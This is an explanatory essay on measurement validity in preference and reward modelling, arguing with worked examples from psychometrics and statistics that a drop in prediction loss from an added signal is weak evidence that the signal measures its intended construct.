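# Why added predictive power is weak evidence that a signal measures the intended construct

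## What does a drop in prediction loss show?

A preference model learns to predict which of two options a person will choose. Statisticians have fitted such models since at least the 1950s, and companies that build AI chatbots now depend on them. People called annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses, and a model trained on their choices predicts which new responses people will prefer. A preference model that scores each response is called a reward model, and developers use its scores to train AI models or select their outputs.

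Annotators disagree, so researchers often give the model an extra input besides the two options, such as the annotator's age, the seconds the annotator took to answer, or a written description of the annotator's values. This extra input is called a conditioning variable. If a researcher adds a column headed "values" and the model's predictions improve, the improvement is only weak evidence that the column measures people's values.

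That conclusion is about a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's values or the strength of a preference. The column is the signal, the recorded variable that is supposed to measure the construct. The choice is the criterion, the recorded outcome that the signal helps to predict. The improvement shows a relation between the signal and the criterion, but doesn't by itself show that the signal measures the construct.

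Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short "value profile" of that person. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings, with or without the profile. They define the profile's predictive information as the drop in loss on people the second model never saw in training. On all four of their large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, the best profiles lowered the loss significantly and kept over 70% of the usable information in the past ratings. On a smaller and noisier set of chatbot preferences, the profiles that best divided people into groups included phrases such as "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers". The drop in loss doesn't show whether that phrase describes a value or a taste for long answers.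 Sorensen and colleagues concede that the profiles are guesses, and that several underlying values could fit the same ratings.

### Scores, probabilities and log loss

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person chooses A over B. $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two options, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, it is about 70%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

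The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the quantity behind each score as a latent strength that the observed preferences reflect noisily. Nobody observes this strength directly, so fitting selects the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the probability is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. A probability of 50% may therefore mean that the annotators are undecided, or that half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. A model without information about the annotators can't distinguish these cases.

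To grade the predictions, researchers usually take the log loss. If the model gave probability $q$ to the choice that the person in fact made, the penalty is $-\ln q$, in units called nats. A coin-flip prediction of 50% costs 0.693 whatever happens. A prediction of 90% costs 0.105 if it comes true, while one that gave the actual choice only 1% costs 4.6. The average penalty over many choices is the prediction loss, and the fall in that average when a signal joins the model is the signal's predictive gain. (Some researchers report the rise in accuracy instead.)

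For an ideal predictor, one that knows the true probabilities, the expected gain has an exact meaning:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(Y \mid X)] - \mathbb{E}[-\ln p(Y \mid X, Z)] = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z) = I(Y; Z \mid X)$$

- $Y$ is the choice, $X$ is everything the model already had (here the prompt and the two options), and $Z$ is the added signal.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population of people and pairs, and the vertical bar reads "given".
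- $p(Y \mid X)$ is the true probability of the choice for someone who knows $X$.
- $H(Y \mid X)$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the choice that remains once $X$ is known.
- $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is the conditional mutual information, the part of that remaining uncertainty which $Z$ removes.

In *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023) prove a version of this identity to help decide which piece of information to pay for next, such as another lab test for a patient. For that purpose, it doesn't matter what the test really measures. A proof in *MinShap* (2026), a work on redundant features, shows that the gain is zero exactly when the choice and the extra variables $Z$ are independent given $X$. So a positive gain shows that choices vary with $Z$ among cases with the same $X$, but the identity has no term for a construct.

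### One gain under three names

An invented example makes this concrete. Annotators compare a longer answer with a shorter one, and the longer one appears on the left half the time. The annotators come in two groups of equal size. Group 1 chooses the longer answer 70% of the time and group 2 chooses it 30% of the time. Across all choices the population divides like this:

| | Chose the longer answer | Chose the shorter answer |
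|---|---|---|
| $Z = 1$ | 35% | 15% |
| $Z = 2$ | 15% | 35% |

Without the group as an input, a model can do no better than predict 50% for every pair, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding the group lets it assign the longer answer a probability of 70% or 30%, depending on the group, for a loss of $-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.611$. Loss falls by 0.082 nats per choice, and accuracy rises from 50% to 70%.

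$Z$ could represent several things. It could be values, with group 1 prizing thoroughness and group 2 prizing brevity. It could be recruitment site, with one site telling its annotators to reward detail and the other telling them to work fast. Or it could be screen layout, with one layout showing both answers in full and the other cutting long answers off behind a button that few people pressed. The gain is 0.082 in each case, because it is calculated only from the four percentages in the table. All three explanations make the gain equally probable, so the gain by itself is no reason to shift belief from one to another. Collecting a million more choices would make the estimate of the gain more precise, but it wouldn't help distinguish the explanations.

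The explanations do differ in what would happen after an intervention, such as showing everyone the full-length layout. This would remove the difference between the groups if layout caused it, but not if values did.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) presents a method for dividing a model's predictive power among its inputs. An input's share stays the same under any reversible recoding, such as replacing gene counts with their logarithms. Renaming a column doesn't even change its values, so it leaves the share unchanged too.

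Real data behave this way too. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many subsets of two preference datasets and compared performance on pairs the models had seen with performance on pairs they hadn't. In one dataset, performance fell sharply on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. They found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had run to reach less educated people. The drop could reflect either education or recruitment wave, because the two variables are nearly identical in those data.

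Several terms describe how a signal can predict well without measuring what its name suggests:

- A confound is a third factor that is related to both the signal and the criterion and can explain their association.
- A shortcut is a feature that predicts the criterion in the data at hand but fails when conditions change.
- Leakage is information in training or testing that would not be legitimately available when someone uses the model.
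- A demographic proxy is a variable that predicts because it stands in for group membership rather than for the construct.

### Predictors that are not ideal

The identity assumes a predictor that extracts everything the data contain. Real models don't, so the gain tracks information even less closely. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of the information that a given family of models can use, and Sorensen and colleagues build their own measure on it. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when the models are unlimited, but can differ from it when they are limited. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but a realistic reader can predict far more from the decrypted text.

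A preference model may be too weak to use the information in a signal, in which case the signal doesn't lower its loss. A signal may also lower the loss without adding any information to $X$, because it puts what $X$ already contains into a form the model can use more easily. An example would be a "values relevant to this question" label that a language model writes after reading only the question.

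Something similar seems to happen in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where models judge whether a given annotator will find a text offensive. Each model first estimates what share of a broad crowd would find the text offensive, which shouldn't depend on who the annotator is. Yet telling the models about the annotator's background improved this estimate. For models working from prompts alone, the background information reduced the mean squared error of the average estimate for each text from 0.065 to about 0.05.

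Predictions improved partly because the estimates became less extreme. Without the background information, models put the offended share below 10% for 37.1% of texts. With it, they did so for about 26%, and the true figure was 16.8%. Wang and colleagues plausibly interpret this as greater sensitivity to disagreement among annotators. If so, some of the gain comes from reducing the model's overconfidence about the crowd, which may not have required the annotator's actual background. When the models reasoned explicitly about background, they also had modest but real success in predicting how particular groups differ from the crowd, and only this part of the gain has much to do with background itself.

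### Prediction, cause and measurement

People cite a predictive gain in support of three claims that are easy to confuse: that $Z$ helps predict the choice, that $Z$ causes the choice, and that $Z$ measures some construct $C$.

A drop in loss on fresh data from the population where the model will be used directly shows that $Z$ is useful there, at least until conditions change. $Z$ causes the choice only if changing $Z$, with all else held fixed, would change the choice. $Z$ measures $C$ only if differences in $C$ produce the differences in $Z$, without too much influence from other things. Psychologists call this last property construct validity, and they treat predictive gain, which they call incremental validity, as one kind of evidence for it among several.

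None of the three guarantees the others. In the invented example, if layout is the real explanation, then $Z$ causes choices but doesn't measure anyone's values. A questionnaire about values might measure them quite well without causing any choices, since answering it doesn't make a person prefer long answers. A sound measure can also fail to improve prediction. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the simplest case, a noisy copy of a variable that the model already has. The copy is strongly associated with the outcome but contributes nothing beyond the original.

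In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave people in four Asian countries an established questionnaire on basic values, then asked them to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. A person's questionnaire profile correctly ordered pairs of values about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This small gain could mean that the questionnaire is a poor measure, or that it measures general values properly but general values don't predict much about particular cases. Yao and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the second, but the result is consistent with both.

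Yao and colleagues also took an existing set of chatbot conversations, kept the ones meant to be about values or controversial subjects, and had a language model sort the reasons users gave for preferring one response. Only 11.4% of the feedback cited agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% cited helpfulness and 29.5% cited factual accuracy. People don't always report what influenced them, so 11.4% may well be too low. But if the true proportions are anything like these, a signal could improve predictions of these choices much more by tracking what people find helpful than by tracking what they value.

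## Why do psychologists ask for more than prediction?

As Shepard recounts in *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993), psychologists from 1920 to 1950 judged a test mainly by what it predicted. They decided whether it measured what it was supposed to measure by using a single correlation between test scores and a criterion, such as job performance. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two quantities have no straight-line relation.) In 1946 J. P. Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". By that standard, a column headed "values" that predicts people's choices is valid for those choices, and no further evidence is needed.

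Some psychologists had doubts even then, because a test can correlate with a criterion for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Shepard repeats an example in which arm length correlated with packing speed on an assembly line because testers had seated people at an arbitrary distance from the materials. Arm length would help predict packing speed at those benches, but it doesn't measure packing skill, and moving the chairs could remove the correlation.

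The criterion can be poor as well. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a researcher who suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid. The researcher uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. When questioned, the psychiatrist admits that one patient rated "rigid" was rather easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. The rating is also a fallible sign, and it is the criterion only because the researcher chose it.

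Their example of a measure that succeeded is the thermometer. People first took it seriously because its readings agreed with how hot things felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and fitted a theory of heat, so scientists came to trust it over touch. If validity were only correlation with the original criterion, every disagreement between the thermometer and touch would count against the thermometer.

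### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl wanted a way to validate tests when no available criterion fully defines the quality being tested. Suppose that a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. We can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting the correlation, but we have to interpret it to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might measure academic ambition instead, because ambitious students would sweat over a failed exam too.

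More facts help to decide whether the test measures anxiety or ambition. In their example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly a student's thinking is disrupted by painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. This whole pattern fits anxiety but not ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of expected relations a nomological network ("nomological" means "concerning laws"). Its links can join observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, or constructs to other constructs. These links give the construct its meaning, and some of them must lead to observations, or nobody could test the theory. Here is a small invented network for strength of preference, meaning how much more a person values one option than the other:

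- The stronger the preference, the more often the person makes the same choice when the pair comes up again a month later.
- The stronger the preference, the more money the person will give up to get the preferred option.
- The stronger the preference, the faster the choice.
- The stronger the preference, the more confident the person is (confidence is a second construct).
- The longer the options take to read, the slower the choice, whatever the strength of the preference.

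Suppose a researcher proposes response time as a signal of preference strength. The network then implies that, among pairs of similar length, people should repeat their fast choices more often than their slow ones and pay more to get what they chose. Making the preferred option better should also speed up the choice. If response time mainly reflects reading speed, it should track how fast each person reads unrelated texts, and there is no particular reason for it to track how much they would pay. Lower prediction loss can't distinguish these two explanations, because fast readers may also choose differently from slow ones.

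Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions of very different kinds than to many similar ones. Each new kind of prediction relies on a largely separate part of the network, so a rival explanation must account for more. Ten predictive gains on ten sets of chatbot comparisons would probably be weaker evidence than one gain plus good results on repetition and payment.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If people don't pay more for the options they chose quickly, response time may not measure strength. Or the network may be wrong, perhaps because payment depends mostly on how much money people have. Or the experiment may have failed, say because slow internet connections made the timings too noisy. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and Cronbach and Meehl require new data for any revised test or theory.

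They also wanted researchers to estimate how far a test measures a construct, instead of declaring the test "valid". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two measures have in common. Suppose creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, perhaps at least 36% is relevant. The second figure is tentative because the test and the task may share something besides creativity.

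Building a network takes a lot of work. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers do what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that nobody knows the construct validity of many popular measures.

### Separating the trait from the method

Two measures can also agree only because they use the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a study in which interviews measured people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers. Attitudes to father and boss correlated 0.64, but this isn't good evidence of a general attitude to authority, because attitudes to father and peers correlated 0.65 and peers aren't authorities. When the researchers measured one attitude by interview and the other by a checklist, the father-boss correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08.

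Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. For example, suppose a company wants to know how strong its annotators' preferences usually are and how much effort the annotators make. It measures both traits by self-report, on a seven-point scale. It also measures both by timing, counting fast choices as strong preferences and a prompt start on each new comparison as effort. These are invented correlations across annotators, with reliabilities (the share of each measure's variance that is not random error) in brackets:

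| | Strength, self-report | Effort, self-report | Strength, timing | Effort, timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, self-report | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, self-report | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Strength, timing | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Effort, timing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a matrix:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate 0.30, which is a modest pass.
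- This correlation should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. It is, at 0.30 against 0.10.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Here it fails badly, at 0.30 against 0.65.
- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other whatever the method. Two traits have only one correlation between them, so a real study would need more traits to check this.

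If self-report and timing have only the traits in common, we can split the variance of each score into a trait part, a method part and random error. The trait part is 0.30, the correlation between two measures of the same trait by different methods. Different traits correlate 0.65 when measured by the same method and 0.10 when measured by different methods. The overlap between the traits therefore explains 0.10 of the 0.65, and the method explains the other 0.55. Random error makes up the remaining 0.15 of the variance. A researcher who saw only the reliability of 0.85 would think each score an excellent measure, although 55% of its variance comes from the method and only 30% from the trait.

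The part of the timing scores that comes from the measurement method might reflect an annotator's general quickness or the speed of the internet connection. If quick annotators skim and therefore choose shorter answers, adding "preference strength, by timing" to a preference model would improve its predictions even if strength of preference contributed nothing to the improvement.

Real matrices often give poor results too. Campbell and Fiske reprint one covering 166 people, with peer ratings and objective measures of both intelligence and effort. The peer ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with the objective measure of intelligence and also 0.46 with the objective measure of effort, so the first correlation is weak evidence that the ratings measured intelligence in particular. In most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found, method accounted for more of the variance than the traits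 did.

One weakness of their procedure is that it uses raw correlations. Random error pulls these towards zero, so a trait can fail a comparison because one measure is noisy. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep the comparisons but first use several questions per trait to estimate the correlations without that error. They then add significance tests. They also point out that a "method" can be worth studying in its own right. A psychologist might want to measure general quickness, for example, even though it is a nuisance to someone studying preferences.

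### Too much in a score, or too little

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, put method effects into a wider category called construct-irrelevant variance, which is any reliable variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. For example, a history test with difficult wording underestimates how much history poor readers know.

Messick adds, however, that if the only aim is to predict a criterion that itself requires reading, such as grades in a course with long set texts, the reading component is relevant to the criterion and helps prediction. Rewriting the test in plain words could therefore make it a better measure of historical knowledge but a worse predictor of grades. So a researcher who keeps whichever version predicts best may keep the more contaminated one.

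The opposite fault is construct under-representation, where a measure leaves out important parts of the construct. Suppose a "values" signal records only how much people care about politeness. It might predict choices between chatbot responses quite well if most pairs differ in tone, but it would miss honesty and fairness. The gain in predictive power can't reveal the omission, because the model is scored only on the choices in the data.

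Researchers can disagree about what is irrelevant to a construct. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power" in American teaching standards. Researchers therefore have to define a construct before they can decide what is irrelevant to it.

### Should validity be about causes or uses?

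Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. The definition doesn't require the test to correlate with a criterion. A thermometer is valid even where temperature predicts nothing anyone cares about. Arm length doesn't measure packing skill, however well it predicts packing speed, because differences in skill don't cause differences in arm length.

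This definition seems right about what "measures" means, but it doesn't specify how strong the cause must be. In the invented matrix, strength of preference causes some of the variation in the timing scores, so the definition, read literally, makes them valid even though more than half of their variance comes from the method. Researchers would still need something like Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to find out how much of the variation in scores reflects the construct.

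The measurement theorist Michael Kane, building on Messick, starts from what people do with scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes this as justifying the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation and use. Shepard, who borrows from Kane, gives the example of some American schools that use readiness tests to decide which children should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. A correlation between the scores and later school performance isn't enough to justify this use, because low scorers who wait must also do better than they would have without waiting. The studies Shepard cites found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm.

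Suppose a developer gives fast choices more weight in training a preference model because they supposedly express stronger preferences. On the causal account, speed measures strength only if differences in strength produce the differences in speed. On Kane's account, the developer has to defend every step from the recorded seconds to the decision about training. These steps include the claims that the clock recorded the annotator's speed and not the internet connection's, that fast choices express strong preferences, and that giving strong preferences extra weight produces a better model. Better predictions might support the whole procedure while leaving the claim about strength untested. If the developer drops that claim and says only that the weighting improves predictions, the argument has fewer steps and predictive evidence may be enough.

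Freiesleben uses these accounts to ask when a high score on an AI benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing models, justifies saying that a large language model can reason. Freiesleben thinks the causal account demands too much. It requires reasoning to exist inside the model as a cause of its answers, but research on the insides of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Kane's account does little to explain what reasoning is. Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, and wants researchers to write one down before they build a benchmark.

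The proposal uses a network from a well-supported theory of human abilities. In Freiesleben's example, scores for reasoning should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory doesn't apply to language models, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

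Borsboom and colleagues had already objected to this kind of approach, arguing that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. This is fair, but a measure can meet that condition and still measure something else.

The existence of preference strength in people is much less doubtful than the existence of reasoning in a language model, since people presumably do prefer some things more strongly than others. But the network is harder to test for human preferences, because annotators have to come back for each new measure, while researchers can easily run the same model on another hundred benchmarks.

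### What incremental validity was meant to add

Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit the idea of incremental validity to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test for practical use should improve on predictions from easily obtained information, such as a brief case history or a short interview. Sechrest proposed this as an extra requirement, in addition to the evidence that Campbell and Fiske had asked for. It was meant to identify tests that are sound measures but not worth a clinic's money.

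How much a test adds depends on what is already in the model. Suppose test A alone accounts for 15% of the variance in a criterion, test B alone for 20%, and both together for 24%. B adds 9 percentage points if A is entered first, but A adds only 4 if B is entered first, because the 11 points the tests share are counted toward whichever is entered first. Hunsley and Meyer therefore want researchers to choose the order in advance and have good reasons for it. They warn against letting software choose the order, because it tends to do so based on chance patterns in the sample.

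The general formula for adding test A to test B, when $Y$ is the criterion, is:

$$r_{\text{added}} = \frac{r_{YA} - r_{YB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{AB}^2}}$$

Each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between the two variables in its subscript, and the square of $r_{\text{added}}$ is the extra share of variance explained. Suppose test A correlates 0.30 with the criterion and test B correlates 0.50. A adds 9 percentage points to the variance explained if the two tests are uncorrelated and nothing if they correlate 0.60, though A may measure the same thing in both cases.

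Psychologists have no agreed threshold for a meaningful gain. In research on hiring, tests of general mental ability correlated 0.51 with job performance, and adding a sample of the actual work raised the combined correlation to 0.63. The researchers treated this 24% increase in validity as a 24% increase in the usefulness of the hiring procedure. For clinical work, Hunsley and Meyer suggest that an $r_{\text{added}}$ of 0.15 to 0.20 is a reasonable contribution from a third predictor. Both standards measure how much a test improves prediction, so a contaminated test can still meet them.

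The gain also depends on how people combine the predictors. Most studies use regression to find the best-fitting weights, but employers often add scores with equal weights or make candidates pass one test before they take the next. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows that under these procedures a second predictor's gain can disappear, and the two predictors together can even do worse than the first alone. Suppose two uncorrelated tests correlate 0.50 and 0.10 with job performance. With the best weights, the combined correlation is $\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.51$, barely above the first test's 0.50. With equal weights, it falls to $(0.50 + 0.10)/\sqrt{2} = 0.42$.

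Some gains in predictive power come from flaws in the study. In criterion contamination, the test results influence the criterion, as when teachers see pupils' intelligence scores before rating their intelligence. Hunsley and Meyer describe a related problem, source overlap. If parents fill in a questionnaire about a teenager, and the diagnosis comes from an interview with the same parents, the questionnaire will look better than it should, and teachers' ratings of the teenager will look worse.

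The value profiles that Sorensen and colleagues tested may have some source overlap, because each profile and the ratings it helped to predict came from the same person. A habit of rating everything highly could affect both, which would improve the predictions even though the habit is not a value.

Some researchers use predictive gains as evidence about constructs, for a sensible reason. If response time improves the predictions of a model that already includes a measure of reading speed, then reading speed apparently can't explain the whole gain. But this works only if the model's measure of reading speed is good. As Sechrest knew, a measure can add to prediction just because it is more reliable than the ones before it, so response time could improve the predictions just by being a second, less noisy measure of reading speed.

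## How can a signal add prediction when the thing it measures adds none?

On hot days people buy more ice cream, and more of them go swimming, so more of them drown. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days of this kind. Ice cream sales correlated 0.49 with deaths in swimming pools. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, the correlation fell to −0.02, as it should. (To control for temperature is, roughly, to compare days that were equally hot. Statisticians call the correlation that remains a partial correlation.)

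Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, so 60% of their variance was random error. When they controlled for the ratings, the partial correlation between ice cream and drowning was 0.33 and highly significant. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and got a false result of this kind in 92% of the runs. A reliability of 0.40 is fairly typical of a single questionnaire item. The sum of six such items would have a reliability of about 0.80, which psychologists usually accept.

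Epidemiologists call this problem residual confounding. The ratings measure temperature imperfectly, and ice cream sales contain additional information about it. A forecaster who had only the ratings would be right to add ice cream sales, because they would improve the forecast. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this improvement that ice cream is related to drowning apart from temperature.

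### Where the false contribution comes from

The general case has two constructs that nobody observes and one imperfect measure of each:

- $Y$ is the criterion.
- $T_1$ is the construct that the signal is meant to measure, and $X_1$ is the signal, with reliability $\alpha_1$.
- $T_2$ is the confounding construct, and $X_2$ is the control, a measure of $T_2$ with reliability $\alpha_2$.
- $\rho_2$ is the correlation between $T_2$ and $Y$, and $\delta$ is the correlation between $T_1$ and $T_2$.

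Suppose that $Y$ depends only on $T_2$. Then $T_1$ adds nothing for anyone who knows $T_2$, but it still has a correlation of $\rho_2\delta$ with $Y$ because it is related to $T_2$. Random error in a measure multiplies its correlations by the square root of its reliability, so a researcher will observe these three correlations:

$$r_{Y1} = \rho_2\,\delta\sqrt{\alpha_1} \qquad r_{Y2} = \rho_2\sqrt{\alpha_2} \qquad r_{12} = \delta\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}$$

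The partial correlation between the criterion and the signal, controlling for $X_2$, is then:

$$r_{Y1\cdot 2} = \frac{r_{Y1} - r_{Y2}\,r_{12}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{Y2}^2)(1 - r_{12}^2)}} = \frac{\rho_2\,\delta\sqrt{\alpha_1}\,(1 - \alpha_2)}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_2^2\alpha_2)(1 - \delta^2\alpha_1\alpha_2)}}$$

The subtraction in the numerator removes only a share $\alpha_2$ of the confounding. Unless the signal is pure noise, the difference is zero only if the control is perfectly reliable ($\alpha_2 = 1$) or there is no confounding path ($\rho_2 = 0$ or $\delta = 0$).

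If $\rho_2 = 0.6$, $\delta = 0.7$, $\alpha_1 = 0.8$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.6$, the numerator is $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.894 \times 0.4 = 0.150$ and the denominator is 0.774. The partial correlation is therefore about 0.19, even though $T_1$ adds nothing. The signal raises the share of variance explained from 21.6% to 24.6%. Its $r_{\text{added}}$ is 0.17, a reasonable contribution by Hunsley and Meyer's standard for clinical work. If all the variables are normally distributed, the prediction loss falls by 0.019 nats. Testing the model on new people wouldn't reveal any problem, because the gain would appear there too.

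A better control shrinks the false contribution, but slowly:

| Reliability of the control | False partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 |

### Why more data makes the error more certain

Researchers usually set significance tests to give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often the test would indicate that $T_1$ made a contribution of its own when it made none. In the table below, $r$ is both the correlation between the two constructs and the correlation between $T_2$ and the criterion. The signal and the control are equally reliable.

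| People | $r$ | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises down the table even though the confounding gets weaker. In the bottom row, at a reliability of 0.4, the formula gives a false partial correlation of only about 0.015, but a sample of 30,000 is usually large enough to distinguish that from zero. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty around the estimate but not its bias.

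Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, prove that the false positive rate approaches 100% as the sample grows if the confounding path exists and the control contains some error. They also simulated 75 million datasets. In one set of conditions, both measures had a reliability of 0.90, which most psychologists would consider excellent, the confounding construct explained half the variance in the outcome, and the two constructs were very closely related. The false positive rate was 16% with 50 people, 59% with 250 and 99% with 1,000. In another simulation, the second construct had a small negative effect, but the regression often produced a significant positive estimate because of noise in the control.

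Reporting the size of an effect instead of its significance doesn't help much. Westfall and Yarkoni consider a case with strong confounding, reliabilities of 0.4 and a true partial correlation of 0.01. In samples of 100 people, the estimates average 0.22, and 95% of them lie between 0.02 and 0.40, which excludes the true value.

They also found that error rates usually peak when reliability is moderate, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If both measures are very noisy, the signal is too poor to show any association, true or false. If both are very reliable, the control works well. In the worked example, if both measures have the same reliability, the false partial correlation is 0.12 at a reliability of 0.1, 0.18 at 0.4 and 0.06 at 0.9.

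Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that this pattern depends on the two reliabilities being equal. When they let the two vary separately, a more reliable control always reduced the false association, so it would be wrong to infer from Westfall and Yarkoni that a moderately reliable control is worse than a very poor one. A more reliable *signal*, however, strengthens the false association. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020) found the same in simulations in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*. With 500 people, a control of reliability 0.4, and a signal and outcome of reliability 0.8, they estimated a false positive rate of 78%.

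A company that times its annotators to the millisecond but measures the quality of each response with one rough score makes a false finding about response time more likely. Zoh and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to spend money on measuring the nuisance variable than on measuring the variable they care about.

Residual confounding led some people to conclude that Head Start, an American programme for disadvantaged young children, was harmful. Brunner and Austin recount early analyses in which children who attended a short summer version did worse on an educational test than children who hadn't attended, even after the analysts controlled for socioeconomic status. In 1970 Donald Campbell and a colleague objected that the measure of socioeconomic status contained error, so the comparison was still partly between poorer and richer children. Later analyses that allowed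 for this error ruled out harm, but their results differed on whether the programme helped.

### One construct under two names

Researchers also use regression to argue that two constructs are distinct. If a measure of each construct predicts an outcome after controlling for the other measure, researchers conclude that the two constructs contribute separately. Westfall and Yarkoni call this the argument for separable constructs, and show that both measures often pass this test even when they measure the same construct.

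Suppose two questionnaires both measure the same construct with a reliability of 0.8, and the construct correlates 0.5 with the outcome. Each questionnaire alone explains 20% of the variance. Together they explain 22.2%, because their errors are independent and partly cancel when the model combines them. Each therefore adds prediction to the other. With 300 people, both are significant in more than 65% of samples, and with enough people they nearly always are. A reward model that predicts better with separate scores for "helpfulness" and "thoroughness" than with either score alone may just be combining two noisy measurements of one thing.

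A related argument is that a new measure is better than an old one because only the new one is significant when both are in the model. Westfall and Yarkoni's example is a new scale for measuring shame, which predicted symptoms of depression when an older scale in the same model did not. But chance alone can put one measure just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. When the two constructs contribute equally, this argument's false positive rate typically peaks between 50% and 65%. A researcher who wants to know whether one construct contributes more should test the difference directly.

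### Putting reliability into the model

Westfall and Yarkoni propose using a structural equation model, which estimates the relations between constructs rather than between their measures. The researcher measures each construct in several ways, for example with several questionnaire items. The model estimates how reliable these measures are from the correlations among them, and uses this to undo the shrinkage that random error causes.

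In the worked example, dividing each observed correlation by the square roots of the relevant reliabilities turns 0.376, 0.465 and 0.485 back into 0.42, 0.60 and 0.70. The numerator becomes $0.42 - 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0$, so the false contribution disappears.

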